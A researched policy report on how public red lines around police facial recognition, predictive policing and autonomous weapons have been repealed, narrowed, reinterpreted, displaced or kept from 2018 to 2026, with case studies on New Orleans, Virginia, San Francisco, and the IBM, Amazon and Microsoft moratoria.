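# How red lines on military and policing uses of AI eroded, and which ones held

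## What counts as a red line, and how one fails

A red line on AI is a public commitment never to use AI, or allow its use, for a specific purpose, whatever the benefit. Since 2018, legislatures, city councils, technology companies and armed forces have drawn red lines around police and military uses, mainly facial recognition, software that predicts where crime will occur or who will be involved, and weapons that select their own targets. Some of these commitments no longer exist, others remain in force with significant exceptions, and some still hold.

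A red line is meant to be absolute. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions", and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, refers to uses too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what an AI system may do by itself, such as copying itself or breaking into computers. Almost all police and military red lines are of the first kind, so crossing one is an official's decision, and any penalty usually comes afterwards. The group also wants red lines to be clear, obviously justified and universal. Few police or military lines are universal, since a city's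 ban, for example, applies only within that city. Even the group's own rule against AI systems physically attacking people may allow an exception for regulated military use.

Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons was a red line in the strict sense, even though Google dropped it in 2025, because a red line is a promise never to do something, whether or not the promise lasts. A moratorium is weaker from the start, because it is temporary or because whoever declared it can lift it. In June 2020, for example, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition for one year. An AI company's usage policy tells customers what they may not do with its models. It can contain a red line among many ordinary terms of service, such as Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. Some prohibitions have carve-outs, or written exceptions. The EU's AI Act bars police from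 scanning faces live in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding a missing person.

### The technologies and the contract clause

Police use facial recognition in two ways. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database after the event. Live facial recognition scans the faces of everyone who walks past a camera and compares them with a watchlist on the spot. EU law calls this real-time remote biometric identification. A ban on the live kind leaves the retrospective kind legal.

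Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, chooses and attacks targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Supervised weapons, which an operator can watch and stop, fall between the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive bans none of these weapons, despite "a number of news reports" to the contrary. The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

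Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how an army chooses to use it. Anduril's Altius drone can find, track and strike a target by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. The drone could therefore be an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

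A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Human review is that person's check before anyone uses force or makes an arrest. The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover most decision-support software, which fires nothing itself. This gap matters more each year. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is fired.

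The "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets a customer use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the vendor. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the wording into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that in practice any use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. The law of war and the Constitution still apply, but the vendor can no longer prohibit uses that the law permits or does not address, and the limits change whenever the law does.

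### Who draws a line, and who can erase it

A legislature removes its own red line by passing another statute, which is slow and public. In the European Union, that requires the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments. A city council needs only a majority vote, and in the United States a state legislature can often override the city. Companies can remove theirs most easily, because an executive can approve a new version of a web page.

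Companies also face pressure from customers, and a government is an unusually powerful one. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told agencies, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to end contracts with companies that had repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy on AI. That policy includes the principle that no vendor should be able to block or disable a system the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the order as a threat to AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

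The Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, without congressional approval; the defense secretary must only notify the defense committees within 30 days. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, and Trump's memorandum ordered another update within 90 days. One remedy is to put the rule into statute, as the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June 2026 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee's text would make the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process law, and would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

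Treaties are easier to leave than to repeal. The best-studied example is the moratorium on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982. Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority that the whaling states have never assembled, but a state that lodges an objection is not bound by it. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and came back ten years later with an objection of its own. This history, which *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) covers in detail, is relevant to every treaty now proposed for autonomous weapons.

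### Five ways a line fails

The easiest failure to see is repeal, in which whoever drew the line deletes it. One sentence of Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had included a list of prohibited uses.

Narrowing by exceptions leaves a rule in place while exceptions come to cover more of what it prohibited. The whaling moratorium, for example, exempts whaling for scientific research. In the catch figures that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann collected, Japan killed 424 whales under a research permit, almost as many as the 516 that Norway and Iceland killed commercially under their formal objections to the moratorium.

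Reinterpretation changes what a red line covers without changing its text. Just Security gives a hypothetical case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. The formation counts as a "specific target group" that a human has selected, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to it, has a human still selected the targets? Answering yes would widen what the Pentagon permits without changing the wording of its policy. "Appropriate" human judgment is just as flexible, by design. The US government said in a 2018 paper that the right level differs by weapon, domain and context.

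Displacement moves the conduct to another actor or tool. A police department under a ban can ask a neighbouring department to run the search, and a customer whom one vendor refuses can go to another. The Pentagon now buys AI in a way that makes switching vendors easy. Hegseth's strategy directs programme managers to build systems whose parts they can replace "at commercial velocity", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements with eight AI companies that the Pentagon announced in May 2026. A refusal by any one of them disrupts the Pentagon much less than it would if that company were the only supplier.

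A red line can fail through non-enforcement, when the rule stays in place but nobody checks whether it is followed. In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The vacancies do not prove that anyone broke a rule, but they leave fewer people to notice if someone does.

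These categories describe how a red line fails, not why, and one case can fit several. Pressure from a government customer might lead to repeal at one company and displacement to another.

### When a line has held

A red line has held if the rule still stands, the people it binds still avoid the conduct, and others still treat a breach as a breach. The last two conditions are based on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's work on norms, which are shared expectations about what a state, a police force or a company may do, whether or not they are law. They consider a norm stable while compliance stays comparatively high and the parties still describe non-compliance as non-compliance.

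All three conditions are necessary. Police may ignore a statute, or may comply with it only because they never had the tool. If officers break the rule openly, call this normal practice and meet no objection, the rule has gone even if it is still in the statute book. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann set no threshold for compliance and say that it varies from norm to norm, so some cases will be borderline, and a single breach does not settle them.

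### Disputing how a norm applies, and disputing the norm

People argue about every norm, and the arguments are of two kinds. In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call justificatory, one side denies that the norm should bind anyone. They argue that disputes over application usually strengthen a norm by making its meaning more exact, while sustained disputes over validity weaken it.

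Their example of the first kind is the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members adopted in 2005. It holds that states must shield their people from mass atrocities and that other states must step in if they fail. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its junta refused foreign help, France's foreign minister invoked the principle. Other governments rejected this reading, and the dispute clarified that natural disasters generally fall outside the principle. The dispute over the whaling ban also began as one of the first kind, over who qualified for exemptions, and Japan took great trouble to present its hunt as legal. From the 1990s, Norway, Iceland and a group of Caribbean and African states attacked the ban itself as an intrusion on their right to use their own resources.

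Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that condemnation of whalers weakened but the catch did not rise much. They concluded that the norm against commercial whaling would probably decay without better institutions for settling disputes. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and its return to commercial whaling fit that prediction, although most states still do not hunt whales commercially. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares six norms, including the bans on torture and the slave trade. It supports the general claim with one amendment, that norms stayed robust under disputes over application only if those disputes did not become permanent.

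Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concede that arguments over how a norm applies can narrow its scope as well as widen it. A government could profess support for a ban on autonomous weapons for decades while winning every argument about what counts as one, so that the norm remained valid but covered very little.

According to the same research, a norm that someone has broken and others have defended can be stronger than one nobody has tested. Silent compliance may reflect conviction, or only a lack of opportunity or technology, whereas a breach forces people to show what they think. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example is the United States breaking the torture ban. If Washington claims a special exemption, it concedes that the rule exists, and if other states condemn the breach, they show that they still expect compliance. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of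 Norms* adds that even outright rejection can help settle a norm's meaning, because governments that reject a norm nearly always explain what they are rejecting. Other scholars disagree, including Ryder McKeown, who argues in work on torture that public challenge alone weakens a norm somewhat, even when its defenders win back ground. Both sides accept that breaches destroy a norm when they become routine and draw no reply.

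The Pentagon's dispute with its AI suppliers is about the validity of their red lines. Hegseth and Trump deny that a company has any standing to set them. Hegseth rejected all vendor limits on lawful use, rather than arguing that a limit on autonomous weapons was a poor fit for a particular mission. He did not defend mass surveillance, and Trump's memorandum forbids unlawful mass surveillance.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

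| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google pledges not to build AI for weapons |
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans facial recognition by city departments, including the police |
| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft end or pause facial recognition sales to US police; Santa Cruz, California, bans predictive policing |
| 2022 | New Orleans and Virginia loosen their recent bans on police facial recognition |
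| January 2023 | The Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09 |
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy |
| April 2024 | Journalists describe Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as targets |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge; the EU AI Act's prohibitions begin to apply |
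| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in Pentagon AI contracts |
| February–March 2026 | Anthropic refuses to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance; the Pentagon takes coercive action against it, per Liang |
| May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies, per the White House |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09 |
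| 10 June 2026 | A Senate committee finishes a defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons and a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions |
| By July 2026 | AI automates or advises on steps in targeting in the war in Iran, per Just Security |

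## US city and state bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police, along with every other city department, from using facial recognition. The ban, as amended by the Board of Supervisors later that year, makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology on city-issued software or devices, or to use any information that comes from it. An officer breaks the rule by borrowing another force's login or by asking that force to run the search and send back a name. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines the technology as any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify a person by their face, which covers both retrospective and live searches.

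When San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the ban, Smart Cities Dive noted that federal agencies and private companies could still use the technology in the city. The city code also exempts federally regulated parts of the airport and port.

Other cities followed the same pattern, and ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* gave councils a template with the same four verbs. Many more bans came after June 2020, the month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. That June, the New York Times reported the first known false arrest linked to facial recognition, of a Black man in Detroit, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft ended or paused their sales to US police. Austin, Texas, passed its ban the same month, in a resolution that also restricted chokeholds, tear gas and no-knock warrants. Pittsburgh, Jackson in Mississippi and Portland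 in Maine also adopted bans. By May 2024, voters or lawmakers in 21 cities or counties and in Vermont had prohibited police use, according to an industry trade group's count that MacMillan (2024) cited in the Washington Post.

Some bans made an exception for facial recognition evidence that police did not request. The Berkeley City Council (2019) considered a text under which such evidence would not violate the ordinance if the city had not "intentionally solicited" it. The exception accounts for the fact that police can't control what others send them, but it also lets them benefit from facial recognition as long as someone else decides to run the search. New Orleans included a similar exception in its ban.

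### Virginia replaces its ban with an accuracy test

Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and lifted the ban a year later, effective 1 July 2022. In a May 2022 Reuters report that Carrier Management republished, State Senator Scott Surovell said the technology's developers had little say in the original ban. In 2022 their lobbyists arrived prepared. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate who led the push for the ban, said the companies wanted a template for defeating bans across the country.

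Under the replacement law, police may use a facial recognition tool if it is at least 98 percent accurate in one or more tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The law bars real-time surveillance and the use of a match as probable cause in a warrant application. An officer who misuses the technology can be charged with a misdemeanour. The Security Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include the facial recognition company Clearview AI, called these the strictest rules in the country.

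The 98 percent rule covers only an algorithm's performance in a laboratory. A detective searching with a blurred still from a shop camera may get much worse results, and still has to choose among the candidates the software returns. Washington state, by contrast, requires agencies to test a tool "in operational conditions" before they use it. Critics in Virginia wanted a warrant requirement, so that a judge would have to approve a search however well the software scored.

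Virginia narrowed its ban from all facial recognition to live facial recognition and added a criminal penalty. San Francisco's ban was broader, but the city took no action against its police department when officers broke it.

### New Orleans reverses its ban

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after police commanders had denied that the force used it and then had to admit that it did. The ordinance also banned predictive policing, software that tracks people by characteristics such as clothing, and cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to locate phones. The council dropped a proposed ban on licence plate readers, and local campaigners said that other parts of their proposal were also missing, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). Murders in the city were at their lowest in decades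 at the time.

New Orleans recorded 145 murders in the first half of 2022, more per head than any other US city. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and several business groups asked the council to lift the ban. Councilman Eugene Green's first bill, in February 2022, would have allowed all four banned technologies again. He withdrew it in June and introduced a narrower version that restored only facial recognition and cell-site simulators. The council passed it by four votes to two on 21 July 2022 (Myers, *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*).

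The department still could not run searches itself. An investigator first had to try other means of identification and get a supervisor's permission. The image then went to a state-run centre, which searched mugshots and other identified photographs. Several of the centre's staff had to agree on a match. Officers could make these requests only for 39 violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*.

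The same article wrongly reported that police needed a judge's approval. An amendment requiring judicial review failed in July because one of its supporters, Helena Moreno, was ill and missed the vote. Two weeks later the council passed a separate "guardrails" ordinance by six votes to none, but only after removing a requirement for a judge's approval. The criminal court's judges had objected that nobody had explained how the technology worked or how police would use it, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The final ordinance required quarterly reports to the council on searches and arrests, and banned using the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

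Within 20 months, New Orleans went from banning police use of facial recognition outright to letting the police approve their own requests to use it. The council did specify which crimes qualified, and its 2020 bans on predictive policing and characteristic tracking stayed in force.

### The evidence on errors and on crime

Opponents of facial recognition relied heavily on its errors. NIST tests in 2019 found higher rates of false matches for Black and Asian faces, with the highest rates for Black women. By 2022, developers could point to large accuracy gains reported by NIST and a Department of Homeland Security test that found little variation by skin tone or sex. But the General Services Administration reported that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. A failed match can leave a suspect unidentified, while a false match can lead police to someone who had nothing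 to do with the crime.

MacMillan counted at least seven innocent Americans whom police had arrested after false matches, six of them Black, from lawsuits they filed after prosecutors dropped the charges. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes three cases. Randal Reid, a Georgia man, spent nearly a week in jail over a case in Louisiana, where he had never been. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting without asking about his alibi, and also wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant. Ordinary police work would probably have caught the mistake about Williams, so his case supports the argument for strict procedures as much as the argument for a ban.

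The count of seven cases is almost certainly too low. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it, because officially a match is only a lead. The seven cases show that the harm is real, but not how common it is, because there is also no count of searches from which to calculate an error rate.

A ban justified by error rates also becomes harder to defend as the software improves. Jackson's council justified its ban by saying that the technology misidentifies people of colour, women and children, and Virginia's replacement law addresses that kind of objection with an accuracy test score. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued for years that police use is too dangerous whether or not the software is accurate, and *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World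 Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates that position. Better accuracy does not defeat that argument, but it is harder to persuade a council with it in a year with 145 murders by July.

Supporters of repeal in New Orleans could cite a rise in homicides, but they had no evidence that facial recognition would reverse it. Homicide reports had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the two years before. Part of that rise came before the ban took effect in 2021, and killings were increasing across much of the United States, including in cities that had no ban. A proper test would compare cities that adopted the technology with similar cities that did not, over the same years. Sergeant David Barnes of the New Orleans police told the council that he didn't know how often officers had used facial recognition before the ban or what had come of it. Councilwoman Lesli Harris replied, "You have no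 data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works."

The ACLU of Louisiana said that the ordinance's sponsors had conceded the lack of evidence. Governing reported that the August ordinance ordered the department to review the technology's effectiveness after a year. In 2025 the department was still publicly defending the technology by citing individual successes. After ten men escaped from the city's jail in May, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick pointed out that facial recognition had identified one of them the same day.

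### Project NOLA

While the council debated requests for single searches, a private network was already scanning faces in the French Quarter. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It now collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property, and the owners pay a fee. In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which can run on about 200 of the cameras. The software compares passers-by with "hot lists" of roughly 250 people and produces hundreds of hits on busy days, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some people on the lists are wanted by the authorities, and others are there because Lagarde believes they are involved in serious crime.

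According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, when the software found a match, a mobile app sent officers the person's name and location, and they went to make an arrest. Because these live alerts involved no request, they bypassed every step in the 2022 rules, under which an officer investigating a specific crime makes a request, a supervisor approves it and a state analyst checks the result.

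Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they might break the ordinance. The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May. EPIC called it a clear violation, and the ACLU of Louisiana agreed that local law did not permit live facial recognition from a third party. Kirkpatrick responded by asking for a looser law. Two council members, Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance to let police work with private providers, subject to some rules and reporting duties. According to Bolts, it would have made New Orleans the first US city with a formal programme of live facial recognition.

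The ordinance never reached a vote. The council postponed it several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025. His campaign said the ordinance needed more study, including a review of a new state law on immigration enforcement, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reported. Kirkpatrick's alternative, a city-owned network, also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said people feared the state or federal government would take over any system the city built.

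The 2022 rules therefore survived, and in December 2025 the pause on alerts to city police was still in place. Project NOLA never stopped scanning, and it went on sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. Lagarde said that he also still passed "unsolicited" tips to city police, because he keeps track of whom they are looking for. His wording echoes an exception in the 2020 ban, which let investigators use a match they had not requested. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could get around constitutional limits on the police.

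Private ownership makes the network hard to supervise. Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a public one because any host can unplug a camera. The people being scanned cannot, and public-records laws do not cover Project NOLA, as critics noted in Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. Kirkpatrick, who wants live alerts, makes a similar complaint about private control. The network was still running in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *AI-Powered Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

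Moreno, a sponsor of the guardrails ordinance, is now mayor. On 31 August 2026 her administration announced that New Orleans would not apply to the Trump administration's Model Cities Initiative, a $300 million programme that pays for high-tech policing in return for help with federal priorities, including mass deportation. According to Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*, the city is short of money and had seriously considered applying, and local campaigners had spent weeks opposing an application. The decision left the existing private network in place.

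### Whether police obeyed the remaining bans

Bans in San Francisco, Austin and other cities outlasted the reversals of 2022. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found police who believed they could work around them. Police records that MacMillan obtained are the best evidence of what officers did next.

San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches after the ban. In 2020 and 2021 two officers sent images of robbery, assault and stabbing suspects to a regional intelligence centre, and one of them also sent a request to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches returned a match. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the ordinance and said it had not authorised them, but the city imposed no penalty. The five searches became public because the city's surveillance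 law requires the police to report every year on the technology they use. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, suspects there were many more. He said the force circulated wanted notices to other agencies, which could then search for the faces without being asked. A police spokesman called that a conspiracy theory.

In Austin the practice appears to have been more routine. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, at least six times to ask for searches. Leander sent results in at least seven more cases without a clear request. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches. Some searches produced suspects, at least one of whom was later charged with aggravated assault. Austin's council had tried to prevent this by banning the use of "information obtained"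 from facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. The department said it had never authorised the searches and would review them.

In 2020 Ricky Burgess, then on Pittsburgh's council, warned colleagues that the city already used facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that their ban was "simply for window dressing". Most city police forces can get access to facial recognition elsewhere. At least 26 states let police search driver's licence and ID photographs, according to the National League of Cities (2021).

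San Francisco's ban narrowly meets the three conditions for a line that has held: the rule is still in force, few breaches are known, and the police department describes them as violations. Austin is harder to judge because its officers treated the Leander route as routine until a reporter asked about it. In both cities, breaches could be detected only if they left records, so the totals are minimums.

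San Francisco's ban is also under some political pressure. In July 2026 the Board of Supervisors was due to consider a large bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology (Bultman, 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*). The ban is in the same chapter of the city code as the oversight rules, so a rewrite of that chapter could affect it even if nobody intended to repeal it.

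State limits have been less durable. Vermont's legislature weakened the state's near-total ban in 2021 by allowing searches in child sex crime investigations. California barred police from running facial recognition on body cameras and other mobile devices in 2019, but state senators had added an expiry date, and the rule lapsed on 1 January 2023. Law enforcement opposed the ACLU's attempt to make it permanent, and news reports of smash-and-grab robberies had already made lawmakers less receptive.

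### Federal agents in cities with bans

Immigration agents have done more than neighbouring police forces to bring facial recognition into cities that banned it. Minneapolis has barred its own police from using the technology since 2021. The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026) reports, citing officials, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were scanning faces there in January 2026 with Clearview AI and an app called Mobile Fortify. ICE agents told at least seven US citizens in and around the city that they were being recorded with facial recognition. One of them, a volunteer who was following an agent's car, said the agent walked over and greeted her by her first name.

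The city's ban could not have prevented this, because it does not apply to federal officers. The scale is new, however. Homeland Security had used the Mobile Fortify app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago cited in *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens* (Burke and Tau, 2026). The department says its use of the app is lawful. In June 2026 its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged to Congress that the department had used facial recognition on protesters.

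Federal officials are now extending the tool to local police. A Homeland Security document describes a second app, for local officers who carry out immigration arrests on ICE's behalf. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records and displays an instruction either not to detain the person or to contact ICE for more information. The department keeps every photograph for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The likely users are officers in a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

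A ban like San Francisco's would seem to cover a city officer who used a facial recognition app on a city phone, though an officer working under federal authority might argue otherwise. A city council cannot bind county sheriff's deputies or state troopers who use the same app on the city's streets.

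## Companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police

A city's ban on police use of facial recognition applies only in that city, but a company can refuse to sell the technology to any police force in the country. Over four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a limit on such sales. Differences in the wording of their announcements largely determined what each company could do later.

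IBM was the first of these companies to act. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", as Axios reported in *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). He added that IBM opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or human rights violations, but he did not rule out police as customers in either statement.

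Two days later, in a blog post, Amazon announced a "one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology", which is part of its image and video analysis software, Rekognition. Amazon let organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children keep using the software.

On 11 June 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". Microsoft had no US police customers for the technology at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

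IBM's statement sounded the most final of the three, with no end date and no condition. It also left the company the most room.

### IBM's contracts in Britain

About two months after Krishna's letter, news broke that the UK Home Office had signed a £7 million contract with IBM for a new police data service. IBM was to supply the platform officers would use to access police databases and search for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

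A much larger contract followed on 28 June 2023, for a platform to match fingerprints and faces across British policing, immigration and passports. The Home Office (2023) divided the work into five stages in its award notice. The first two covered police fingerprint searches, the next two moved immigration and passport records onto the platform, and the last was "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The contract was for five years, with an option to extend it by three. The notice listed the value as £65.7 million, which the government later corrected to £54.7 million.

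IBM denied that it had broken its word. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told the journalist Mark Wilding that the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition. He said the British system helps police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. It cannot take in video, which is normally needed to scan a crowd.

Searching stored photographs does differ from scanning crowds, but IBM drew a different distinction in 2020. That September it singled out "one-to-many" matching, which compares one face with a whole database, as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. Wilding pointed out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the British platform does one-to-many matching. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International went further and argued that no one-to-many use is compatible with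 human rights law, which IBM had never claimed.

IBM has a second defence on a literal reading of Krishna's letter. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) names Idemia, a specialist biometrics company, as the source of the algorithm for Britain's planned national face-matching service. If that service runs on IBM's platform, as the 2023 notice implies, IBM hosts another vendor's facial recognition and sells none of its own. But the letter also condemned the misuse of "facial recognition technology offered by other vendors".

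IBM narrowed its commitment by reinterpreting it. The term "general purpose" is loose enough to exclude a system built for one government customer. The police stage had not yet arrived in March 2026, when an MP asked when forces would get the Idemia algorithm. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied that the home secretary had ordered an inspection of retrospective facial recognition, which would cover whether it had led to wrongful arrests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

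### Amazon and the FBI

Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, shortly before it was due to expire, and gave no explanation. ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed the extension, and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said the threats from police use were "identical" to those of a year earlier.

A spokeswoman told Wilding in 2023 that the moratorium was still in place and covered use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". This is narrower than the 2020 blog post, which referred to "police use" of the technology. The 2023 wording excludes Rekognition's other features and police work outside criminal investigations. It may also exclude federal agencies such as the FBI, which are not usually called police departments.

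In January 2024, the US Justice Department's inventory of its AI uses listed an FBI project, Project Tyr, that was in the "initiation" phase of using Amazon's Rekognition software. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition features, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The FBI may have wanted the software only to sort images or find objects in video, which would not have conflicted with Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition.

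The evidence suggests that Amazon kept its promise on local police. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so with the FBI, and the inventories don't help much. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory lists 50 FBI uses of AI, up from 19 a year earlier, and some of them involve facial recognition. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that outsiders had little insight into the quality of the AI the FBI was using.

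### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft kept its promise and wrote it into its contracts. In September 2026 the terms for Azure, its cloud service, still barred any use of its facial recognition "by or for, a police department in the United States", with immediate suspension as the penalty. The words "or for" extend the ban to contractors running searches on a department's behalf. But like Amazon's wording, the clause does not mention federal agencies.

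Microsoft also began requiring all new customers to apply for access to its face recognition tools, as it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In 2023 it disclosed that it had turned down a California police department that wanted live facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras.

In May 2024 Microsoft extended its ban on facial recognition by US police to its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The first wording appeared to bar US police from using the service at all. Microsoft told PYMNTS, for *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*, that it had left out the words "for facial recognition purposes" by mistake, and it restored them. The same rules forbid police anywhere to use the service for live facial recognition on mobile cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft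 further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The rest of the police ban applies only to US police. When Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 over surveillance of Palestinians, it relied on other terms.

The condition Smith attached in 2020 probably helped Microsoft's halt last. Amazon had to decide after a year whether to renew its halt, whereas Microsoft's continues by default until Congress acts. Microsoft also had no US police customers, so the promise cost it little to keep.

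### Axon and its ethics board

Axon, which makes the Taser, is the dominant supplier of body cameras to US police, so facial recognition on its cameras could reach more officers than almost any other product. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts in policing, computer science and civil liberties. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined to join, and some published an open letter objecting to how the board would work. Axon paid members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each full meeting.

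Axon's AI Ethics Board could not block products. Its job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). In return, Axon agreed to consult members early and give them the information they asked for. Members could resign, or publicly criticise any product once Axon had released it, but non-disclosure agreements barred them from publicly discussing products that were in development or that Axon had abandoned.

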